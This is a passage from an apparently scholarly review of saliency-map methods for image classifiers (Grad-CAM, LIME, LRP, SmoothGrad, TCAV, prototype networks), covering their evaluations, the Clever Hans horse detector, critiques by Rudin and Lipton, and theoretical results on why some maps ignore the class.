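Smilkov and colleagues looked for two qualities in saliency maps. A map is visually coherent if its highlights fall on the object rather than the background. Maps are discriminative if, in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" concentrates on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on photographs with a uniform background. To compare discriminativity, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and coloured the difference red and blue. SmoothGrad looked the most discriminative on the images they show.

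A random sample of images is better evidence than a few hand-picked ones, but judging maps by visual coherence assumes that the network relies on the object itself. A faithful map would therefore be marked down if the network recognised trains by the rails. Discriminativity is a fairer test, but it is only a minimum requirement, because a method can pass by highlighting the monkey when the target class is monkey, whatever the network used.

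Judging explanations by eye can also raise trust for poor reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph for which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, so the top label was wrong. LIME highlighted the fretboard as evidence for "electric guitar", and the researchers concluded that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" because it showed the network was not behaving unreasonably. The map makes the mistake look reasonable, but acoustic guitars also have fretboards, so it doesn't explain why the network ranked "electric guitar" above "acoustic guitar".

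### Scores for finding the object

Annotators have drawn boxes around the objects in several large image collections. Researchers can score a map by how well it picks out the same regions, instead of relying on a viewer's impression. Interest in using maps to locate objects dates back to the first gradient maps, which Simonyan and colleagues used as a starting point for cutting objects out of photographs without training a separate system.

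Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet's localisation challenge. They discarded everything in a map below 15 per cent of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected patch that remained and compared it with the annotators' box. For the network's top label, the error rate was 56.5 per cent with Grad-CAM, 57.2 per cent with CAM and 61.1 per cent with the plain gradient. They also used the "pointing game", which counts a hit if a map's brightest point lies on the labelled object. Their version also counted a hit if the map was faint when the network had predicted an object that wasn't in the image. Grad-CAM scored 70.6 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for c-MWP, a rival method.

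These tests are right for finding objects, but they are much weaker evidence that a map explains a classifier, because the annotators drew their boxes without knowing anything about the network. A program that outlined the most prominent object in every photograph without consulting the classifier would score well, and its outlines would stay the same if someone swapped the classifier for a broken one. A faithful map of the rail-dependent network would lose points.

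Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used the boxes the other way round. They took LRP's maps as a guide to the classifier and measured how much it relied on an object's surroundings:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average relevance of a pixel outside the box}}{\text{average relevance of a pixel inside the box}}$$

If pixels outside the box have an average relevance of 6 and those inside have 2, the ratio of outside to inside is 3, which would indicate heavy use of context. One of Bach and colleagues' classifiers had a high ratio for boats, and its maps put most of the relevance on the water below the hull. A peak on the water would count as a miss in the pointing game, but Bach and colleagues treated it as a discovery about the classifier, which they warned would probably do badly on boats out of the water. Their reading depends on the map being faithful, while using the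 pointing game to test explanations depends on the classifier using the object, and the boxes can't show which assumption is correct.

One demonstration in the Grad-CAM paper is open to the same doubt. Selvaraju and colleagues made changes too small to see to a photograph of a dog and a cat, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues present as robustness. It may be, since a class can lose probability merely because another class's score rises. But a user who saw only the "boxer" map could not tell that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

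### Early checks against the model

Some of the founding papers did compare explanations with the model itself. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference and measured how closely each method's ranking of the parts of an image matched occlusion's. On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM averaged 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261, ahead of CAM at 0.208 and guided backpropagation at 0.168. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. The order of the scores supports this conclusion, as far as occlusion is a good reference, but a correlation of about 0.25 is low and leaves most of the variation in one ranking unrelated to the other.

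To get a ground truth for explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read. They trained two kinds of classifier on book and DVD reviews and limited each to ten features per review, so they knew exactly which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. This tested faithfulness directly, but the inputs were words and the models were simple, so the result doesn't carry over to superpixels and a deep network.

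### The husky and the wolf

The best-known early experiment on trust also comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a simple linear classifier on features of these photographs taken from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

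The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels but no explanations. The classifier had labelled eight correctly, but had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

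| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This result is stronger evidence than an attractive picture because the students read the maps correctly and rightly trusted the model less. Few of the early demonstrations tried to show that a heatmap could reduce people's trust in a model.

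The conditions were very favourable, though. The classifier had two possible answers and one planted fault, which anyone could see and name. An attentive viewer could already spot the fault from the classifier's two mistakes, and 12 students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation, although all of them also speculated about other patterns. No second group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking again. The study also had no sound classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether the explanations helped students tell good models from bad ones or would have made them suspicious of any model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. Alqaraawi and colleagues doubt that the result extends to networks with many classes and less obvious faults, though they misreport all ten labels as wrong.

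The LIME paper's larger studies with people used text. Workers recruited online compared two classifiers that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was 94.0 per cent accurate on the usual test data but 57.3 per cent accurate on new web pages, because it had learned from accidental features such as message headers. The second was 88.6 per cent accurate on the test data and 69.0 per cent accurate on the web pages. After seeing the words that each classifier relied on, most workers picked the second, whereas anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the first. Alqaraawi and colleagues object that the study had no comparison group choosing without explanations, so nobody knows how much the highlighted words helped.

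### Grad-CAM's studies with online workers

Selvaraju and colleagues tested discriminativity by asking 43 online workers which of two objects a map depicted. They used photographs that contained exactly two kinds of labelled object and made a map for each kind. With 90 combinations of photograph and object, four methods and nine answers per map, the study collected 3,240 answers. Workers were right 44.44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23 per cent with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The DeconvNet scored 53.33 per cent on its own and 61.23 per cent when combined with Grad-CAM. Adding Grad-CAM clearly helped, but workers were still wrong almost four times out of ten with the best maps, compared with the five out of ten expected from guessing.

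The second study, on trust, used two networks, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet, which scored 79.09 and 69.20 on a standard measure of accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues kept only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so that workers could not tell from the labels which network was better. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

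Since the order of the networks varied at random, workers with no useful information should have averaged about zero. The maps must therefore have contained some clue to the better network, but it is less certain what that clue was. Guided backpropagation produced most of the effect, even though its maps had just done worse than chance at showing which object they were about. Workers may have preferred the neater picture, and the better network may happen to produce neater pictures. The study used only one pair of networks, so it cannot distinguish a general rule from a coincidence. The workers also did not have to decide whether any particular label was wrong, which a user of either network would need to know.

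A third demonstration in the same paper is more convincing, although it had no participants. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. It did well on other photographs from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then counted the men and women in the search results and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept its size the same and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90 per cent on a more balanced test set. The maps had led the researchers to suspect a fault that nobody had planted, and both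 the count and the retraining supported their suspicion.

### The horse detector that read copyright tags

The strongest early success began when Bach and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier, an older type, pools statistics from many small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to them. The deep network had a higher average precision overall, 72.1 per cent against 60.0, but the two were almost level for horses, at 81.6 and 80.5 per cent. From these scores alone, one would have assumed that both had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

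In LRP's maps for a photograph of a horse, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. The average of the Fisher vector maps for many horse photographs also showed high relevance in that corner, so the pattern was not limited to one picture. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector map changed completely, while the deep network's map hardly changed.

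That check still relied on LRP, since it compared one LRP map with another. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), from largely the same group, reported how the classifier's decisions changed when the photographs were edited, which tested the hypothesis from the map without using LRP. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. Cutting it out weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably but left the deep network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector label from "car" to "horse". If the hot corner had been an artefact of LRP, these edits should have made no difference.

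The name comes from a horse called Hans, who seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading his questioners' facial expressions, and he failed when he couldn't see their faces. The tag is a good example of such a cue because no one had planted it as a trap. The preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* notes that such artefacts had gone undetected for almost a decade in a widely used collection.

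The classifier that relied on an irrelevant cue was not a deep network, although people often cite the case in support of heatmaps for deep networks. The deep network had a fault of its own, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane.

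The fault was found with a procedure called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It computes LRP maps for a whole set of photographs, shrinks them to the same size and uses a clustering algorithm to group similar maps. A person then looks at the few groups that stand out. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment. For the deep network's aeroplanes, it separated out the maps that concentrated on the padding, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. The heatmaps contained the evidence, but people saw it only after a computer had sorted them. This supports heatmaps as a tool for developers with time and a large dataset. It gives less support to the hope that a user can look at one map and know whether to trust one label.

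### From demonstrations to tests

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes the development of saliency maps in three stages and finds the same pattern in explanation methods for text and for graph data:

1. Researchers develop a method and demonstrate it in a simple setting, without theoretical guarantees that bear on real tasks.
2. As variants multiply, more thorough evaluation exposes limitations and casts doubt on the method's reliability.
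3. Further tests and metrics give inconclusive or contradictory results, so practitioners can't tell which variant suits their task or when to rely on it.

The first stage of work on saliency maps runs from the plain gradient to SmoothGrad. Chaszczewicz dates the second stage to 2018, when researchers compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose weights they had scrambled. In the third stage, researchers found that many of the metrics for judging maps were themselves unreliable.

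Grad-CAM was evaluated quantitatively, through localisation scores, correlations with occlusion and two studies with online workers. Chaszczewicz therefore overstates the case in claiming, on the basis of Smilkov and colleagues' remark about ground truth, that nobody had evaluated any of the early methods quantitatively. Chaszczewicz is right on the narrower point that these methods came without guarantees about how well their maps correspond to the model's reasoning.

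## The argument that showing where is not explaining why

Some critics objected that even if a heatmap accurately reflects the model, a person still can't read the network's reasons from it. Parts of this objection appeared in the same year as LIME and Grad-CAM, when Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that saliency maps may mislead people about what a model is "focusing on". Rudin (2018) made the objection most bluntly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

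### One dog, two labels

Rudin prints a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps beside it. One map shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other shows the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Rudin concludes that knowing where a network looks doesn't tell the user what it does with that part of the image. She also objects that recent papers tend to print only the map for the correct label. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring, though a network that was wrong every time could produce the same map.

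Rudin's example is a single photograph, and she doesn't name the network or the method behind the maps. The method matters because guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog, but CAM separated a dome from the palace below it. So the example doesn't prove that maps for different classes always coincide, but her argument doesn't require them to, as a small calculation with CAM shows.

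Suppose a network has only two feature maps in its last convolutional layer, one that responds to fur and one that responds to straight edges. In a photo of a dog, their values are 4 and 1 at the face and 0 everywhere else. The class "husky" has a weight of 1 for fur and 0 for straight edges, and "flute" has the reverse. CAM gives the face a value of 4 for "husky" and 1 for "flute". If the software scales each class's map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, the maps for "husky" and "flute" are identical, with one bright spot on the face.

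Both maps are faithful, because the face supplied the whole score in each case. The scaling hides that one score is four times the other, which a printed number could fix. The feature is harder to recover. CAM adds up the contributions of all feature maps at each position, so the final map shows the position but not the feature. Keeping the contributions separate would help little in a real network, which has hundreds of feature maps, none with a label such as "fur". Heatmaps can also fail to show how cues combine. LIME produced identical maps for a network that needed both a locomotive and rails and for a network that needed only one or the other.

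A location is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether the horse detector uses the corner with the copyright tag doesn't need to know what the detector does with it. Rudin herself accepts that saliency maps can help determine which part of an image a classifier leaves out. Even that use requires some care with the method, because Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation can leave blank a region that counts against the class.

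### Asking a more specific question

A comparison between classes recovers part of what the single map lacks. A contrastive map shows which regions favour one class over another. For the plain gradient with its signs kept, this is simply the difference between two maps:

$$\frac{\partial (S_A - S_B)}{\partial I} = \frac{\partial S_A}{\partial I} - \frac{\partial S_B}{\partial I}$$

In the example with fur and straight edges, subtracting the unscaled CAM maps leaves 4 − 1 = 3 at the face. This shows the viewer that the face favours "husky" over "flute", which she couldn't tell from the two identical bright spots, but it doesn't show her that fur is the reason.

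In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2026, first released in November 2025), Elisha, Cohen and colleagues propose sorting maps by the question the user is asking. Their taxonomy has two dimensions: whether the question includes an alternative, and whether it concerns a single class or a group.

| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Named alternative | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

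Mixed questions are also possible, such as why the network chose "sports car" over all other cars. The same highlight can answer one question well and another poorly. For example, fur texture might separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Most early methods answer only the question in the top left cell, so a user who has another one in mind will misread the map.

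Elisha and colleagues also devised a score for each of four types of question. They black out the pixels a map ranks highest, in steps of 10 per cent up to 90 per cent, and record how the class probabilities change. If a map answers "Why car and not truck?" well, blacking out those pixels should lower the probability of the car classes and raise that of the truck classes. In tests of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs, an adapted Grad-CAM scored 22.64 for contrasts between two classes and integrated gradients scored 13.48. The best method, at 25.07, was a newer one that three of the four researchers had helped to develop.

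These numbers are useful for little more than comparing methods. The two-class score measures how far the network's top class leads the runner-up after part of the image is blacked out, but it doesn't subtract the lead from before, so even a map of random pixels could get a positive score. The answer to each question is still a region of the image. The experiments also had no human participants, so they don't establish that people ask these questions or read the new maps correctly.

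### One picture at a time

A heatmap covers one photograph that a classifier has already processed, but a user who trusts the classifier expects it to work on new ones. Lipton points out that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. A linear model's weights, by contrast, apply to every input. If ten maps highlighted rails, a user would suspect that the network relies on rails, but none of the maps would contain a rule for classifying the next photograph.

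A single map can be incomplete even for its own photograph. Li (2021) reports in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* that, for a significant number of images, a network can reach a confident prediction in several ways. It might recognise a train from the front of the locomotive alone, or from the wheels and rails without the front. A heatmap of either set of regions would be correct but would leave out the other. Li's group therefore developed a method that searches for several such sets and displays, in a structured attention graph, how the network's confidence changes with different combinations of regions. The graph shows something of how cues combine, but like a heatmap, it covers only one image.

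This limitation matters more for some tasks than for others. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local interpretability, such as knowing why one loan application was rejected, from global interpretability, or knowing the patterns a model uses in general. They suggest that someone justifying a specific decision may need a local explanation, while someone searching for bias needs a global one. Time also matters, since a scientist may have days to study a model and a doctor at the bedside does not.

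Local maps can also be used to build a global explanation, as when SpRAy sorted the maps of a whole collection. Li's group began with global explanations and came to believe that they couldn't build credible ones without reliable maps of single images.

### The viewer supplies the reason

When a map gives only a location, the viewer has to work out why the location matters. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* calls this the "interpretability gap" and gives an example. A system diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left part of a skin lesion. The dermatologist examines that part, finds a genuine sign of melanoma and assumes that the system relied on it. But the region may also contain a ruler or a surgical mark that often appears with melanomas in the training photographs, and she can't tell which feature the system used. If she finds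 nothing relevant there, she can't tell what the diagnosis is based on.

This problem is worst when the map looks sensible. Nobody could make up a good reason for a horse detector to look at a copyright tag, so the map prompted an investigation. The highlighted fretboard in the LIME paper did suggest a reason for the classifier's answer, and the researchers took it as grounds for trusting the classifier even though it had just mislabelled an acoustic guitar. Heatmaps should therefore be better at exposing a model's reliance on odd parts of an image than at confirming that the model is sound. A fault on the object itself, such as reliance on the wrong feature of the dog's face, would produce a map that looks fine.

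In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues caution against requiring post-hoc explanations for medical systems, partly for this reason. They write that users gain "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the system better (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*). Lipton also worries that a developer who tunes explanations until users like them may end up with plausible but misleading ones. He compares this with college admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination.

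Lipton nevertheless thinks post-hoc explanations can be useful. People explain their own decisions after the fact, perhaps by a different process from the one that produced them, and others still learn from these explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) likewise argues that such explanations have value even if they don't replicate the system's exact reasoning.

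This reply is convincing when someone can test the explanation drawn from a heatmap, as researchers did with the copyright tag and with the gender bias in the doctor and nurse classifier. They used the heatmap as one diagnostic among several, so it only had to suggest where to look. A dermatologist with one patient and one map usually cannot run such a test.

### Undefined goals

Whether a partial explanation is good enough depends on its purpose, and Lipton complained that researchers rarely specified one. They called models interpretable without defining the word. Some meant that a person could step through the whole calculation, others that each part of the model had an intuitive meaning, and others that the model came with helpful pictures or text. A saliency map is an example of the last kind, and a helpful one doesn't make the model interpretable in the other two senses.

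Lipton found "trust" just as vague. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, testing the model's accuracy is enough and an explanation serves no purpose. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation might produce the feeling without justifying it. Trust could also mean being comfortable with handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people also fail, handing over control isn't expected to make results worse, but human supervision may always be worth keeping if the model fails on cases that people find easy. Lipton recommends that papers on post-hoc explanations set a clear objective and give evidence that their explanations achieve it.

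Doshi-Velez and Kim made a similar complaint a year later. Much of the evidence for interpretability, they wrote, rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They didn't dismiss this standard, because human judgement is a reasonable first check on something that is supposed to help humans, but it can't settle which of two methods is better or whether a method will work in another task. They proposed three levels of evaluation:

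- Application-grounded tests put experts to work on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded tests give people a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Forward simulation is an example.
- Functionally-grounded tests use a formal score and no people. They are most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or explanation.

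By this standard, a score for how well a heatmap finds the object needs support from experiments with people before it counts as evidence that the map explains anything to them.

Both papers object that nobody could say whether heatmaps had succeeded, but neither proves that heatmaps fail. Later researchers could meet this objection by defining a task and measuring the result. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that researchers had since corrected many technical shortcomings of individual methods, and argues that they should also ask what allowed those shortcomings to arise.

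### Validation instead of explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept that some systems, such as postal-code readers, need no explanation, because their errors do little harm or because long use has shown that they work. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take a related position on medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, arguing that failures of current explanation methods can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. In the absence of suitable methods, they recommend rigorous internal and external validation, which means testing a model on new cases from the source of its training data and on cases from elsewhere. They regard this as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations and advise against making explainability a requirement for clinical use.

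There is a strong case for using validation to find out how often a model is right, because testing it on a thousand cases gives an error rate and a heatmap doesn't. But a doctor can't tell from an error rate whether the label in front of her is wrong. A heatmap could help her do so only if the maps for wrong labels differed from the maps for right ones in a way that doctors recognised. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current methods are reliable enough for this.

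Validation can also miss a fault that the test data share with the training data. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Data from a second hospital would have confirmed the model's accuracy if that hospital had also given asthma patients extra care.

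Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they can't write down everything they want from a system, and that a test measures only what someone has written down. This is a good argument for understanding a model as well as validating it, but it doesn't show that a heatmap provides that understanding.

### Networks that compare parts with prototypes

Rudin proposes building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation were completely faithful, she argues, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which. This argument applies to LIME, which imitates the classifier with a simpler model. It applies less well to the plain gradient, which doesn't imitate the classifier and can be exactly correct on the narrow question of how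 small changes to each pixel affect the classifier's score. The husky example is the better argument against heatmaps in general because it concerns information they leave out.

Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. A model with three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. Rudin suspects that this is common, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. But this is a conjecture, and her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts such as age. She concedes that interpretability has no clear definition for images, and that a rule using only a few pixels would make no sense. Lipton adds that a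 very long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

For image classification, Rudin describes a prototype network that her group had helped to develop. It works in the way a birdwatcher might justify an identification, by pointing to parts of the bird:

1. During training, the network selects parts of training photographs as prototypes for each class, such as the head of a blue jay.
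2. For a new photograph, it measures how similar the parts of the image are to each prototype.
3. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get the class score.

If $s_j$ is the similarity to prototype $j$ and $w_{cj}$ is that prototype's weight for class $c$, the score is

$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j$$

In Rudin's example, the network labels a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat, feathers and lower body resemble those parts of sparrows in the training set. Like CAM, the network adds up weighted terms, but each of its terms comes with a picture that a person can look at, whereas CAM's terms come from unlabelled feature maps. The network's explanation is the calculation that produced the label.

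A heatmap still marks which part of the bird resembles each prototype, and the prototype shows what that part is being compared to. This only partly explains the classification, because the network learns its own measure of similarity. Two heads might count as similar because of their stripes, their colour or the blurred leaves behind them, and the viewer again has to guess which. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they replaced, but harder to train.

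### Testing a named concept

Concept-based explanations address the missing feature directly. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), a paper that also tested whether people could tell from heatmaps if a network relied on captions. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a user collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures and runs both through the network. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer. The direction in which it moves from "random" to "stripes" is the concept vector $v$. If $a(x)$ stands for the layer's activations for photograph $x$, the sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

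$$D(x) = \nabla_a S_c\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v$$

A positive $D(x)$ means the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which $D(x)$ is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive value, the score is 0.8. The user repeats the procedure with other random pictures to check that the result isn't due to chance.

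In the invented network with fur and straight edges, the concept "fur" would have a positive effect on "husky" and no effect on "flute", a difference that the two identical heatmaps did not show. The result also covers a whole class instead of one photograph. But it doesn't show where the concept appears, and the user has to think of the concept first. Someone who never suspected copyright tags would not have collected pictures of them, but a heatmap could still draw their attention to the corner.

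Li's group tried to avoid this dependence on human ideas, partly because people and machines may reason differently. They trained a small additional network to condense one layer of a classifier into a few features of its own, then drew a heatmap for each. These features didn't always match anything a person would name. For downy woodpeckers, the heatmap for one feature highlighted the red patch on the male's head and a different area on females, which have no such patch. A feature that means "either A or B" can reproduce the classifier's output perfectly without matching anything the viewer can name.

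Researchers in at least one medical field have been slow to adopt the alternatives. According to *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8 per cent of the studies it covered included any form of explanation. Most of those used Grad-CAM, while concept-based explanations and inherently interpretable networks remained largely unexplored.

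## What mathematical analysis proves about the maps

The argument about the husky and the flute applies even if a heatmap reflects the model accurately. Several mathematical results suggest that some heatmaps don't. But each result holds only under its assumptions, and some of those assumptions are far from true of the networks people use.

### Rules that discard negative signals

Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps, but its map of a photograph is nearly the same whether the user asks about "cat" or "dog". Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave one explanation for both facts in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer of weights that produces the class scores. All the weights were drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. They proved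 that if such a network has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the photograph, whatever class the user asks about.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for one small patch $y$ of the photograph. Let $w_i$ be the $i$-th filter and $v_i$ the weight that connects its response at this patch to the class score. Up to a constant, the patch contributes

$$\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(0, v_i)\, w_i$$

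to the map. The sum includes only filters that respond positively to the patch. Such filters tend to resemble the patch, and with enough of them their random differences average out, leaving a picture of the patch. The plain gradient uses $v_i$ in place of $\max(0, v_i)$. Since $v_i$ is negative as often as positive, the resemblance cancels as well and the map is noise, which is the right result for a random network. So the step that makes guided backpropagation's maps sharp also makes them copies of the photograph.

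The DeconvNet produces noise in this small network because it doesn't use information about which filters responded to the patch. When max-pooling is added, its switches mostly select positive responses, so the DeconvNet also recovers the photograph, though never perfectly.

The theorem assumes random weights, so it doesn't cover trained networks. For these, Nie and colleagues give a looser argument based on VGG-16. Its convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and its later layers combine the rest in almost the same way for every class, so the map is a partial copy of the photograph. They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the maps differed much less with guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet than with the plain gradient. The stripes in a Guided Grad-CAM map of a tiger cat may therefore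 appear because the cat has stripes, whether or not the network used them.

Some versions of LRP have a similar problem. Under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, each neuron passes relevance only to inputs that contributed positively. Passing relevance down one layer therefore multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The map at the input therefore has the same pattern whatever relevance comes from the last layers, and only its overall strength can change.

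Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 0.75 of its relevance straight down and 0.25 to the other side. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 0.75 to 0.25 after one layer and 0.625 to 0.375 after two. Starting on the right gives the mirror image. The gap between the two sides halves with each layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.001. If the left neuron stands for "cat" and the right one for "dog", their maps are practically identical at that point. If each neuron instead passes 1.5 straight down and −0.5 to the other side, which also add up to 1, the gap doubles with each layer, so in this example negative relevance keeps the two maps distinct.

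The theorem requires that the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. For matrices without negative entries, orthogonal columns would mean that two neurons draw on entirely separate inputs. Fully connected layers meet the conditions, but convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron sees only a small window. A real network also has a limited number of layers, so the influence of the later ones shrinks without disappearing. To measure how much remains, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random relevance vectors down through trained networks and compared the results. They combined this test with their theory to sort the methods:

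| Method | Does the map lose the later layers' information? |
|---|---|
| LRP with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | Yes, by the theorem |
| LRP with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | Yes in tests, but without a general proof |
| Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet | Yes in tests, through a different mechanism |
| LRP with the basic rule | No |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | No, because they use true gradients |
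| CAM, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME | No |

DeepLIFT, a method that passes down differences from a reference image, also avoids this problem because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. LRP users can apply the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below them. In VGG-16, this combination let the later layers change the brightness of each region of the map, but not the details within it.

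*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that such theories describe known failures but don't predict new ones. It proposes reading these maps as pictures of the input information the classifier used in its decision, not as scores for pixels, and notes that they have helped detect spurious correlations. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest use. A map that looks the same for every class may still draw attention to a ruler beside a skin lesion, but it can't show whether the ruler counted towards "melanoma" or "benign".

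### Same outputs, different maps

A good explanation of a label should not change unless the network's behaviour changes. Two constructions show that some maps, including those from methods that use true gradients, can change even when the behaviour stays the same.

More methods multiply by pixel values than their formulas suggest. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved conditions under which four gradient-based methods are equivalent or approximate each other. Sixt and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that LRP's basic rule gives each pixel its value times its gradient if the network has only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

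The proof goes down one layer at a time. Let $z_j$ be the input to neuron $j$'s ReLU, $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$ its output and $G_j$ the gradient of the class score with respect to $a_j$. Each bias counts as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. Suppose the claim already holds for this layer, so that $R_j = a_j G_j$. For an active neuron, $a_j = z_j$ and therefore $R_j / z_j = G_j$. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. The basic rule then gives input $i$

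$$R_i = x_i \sum_{j:\; z_j > 0} w_{ij}\, G_j = x_i\, G_i$$

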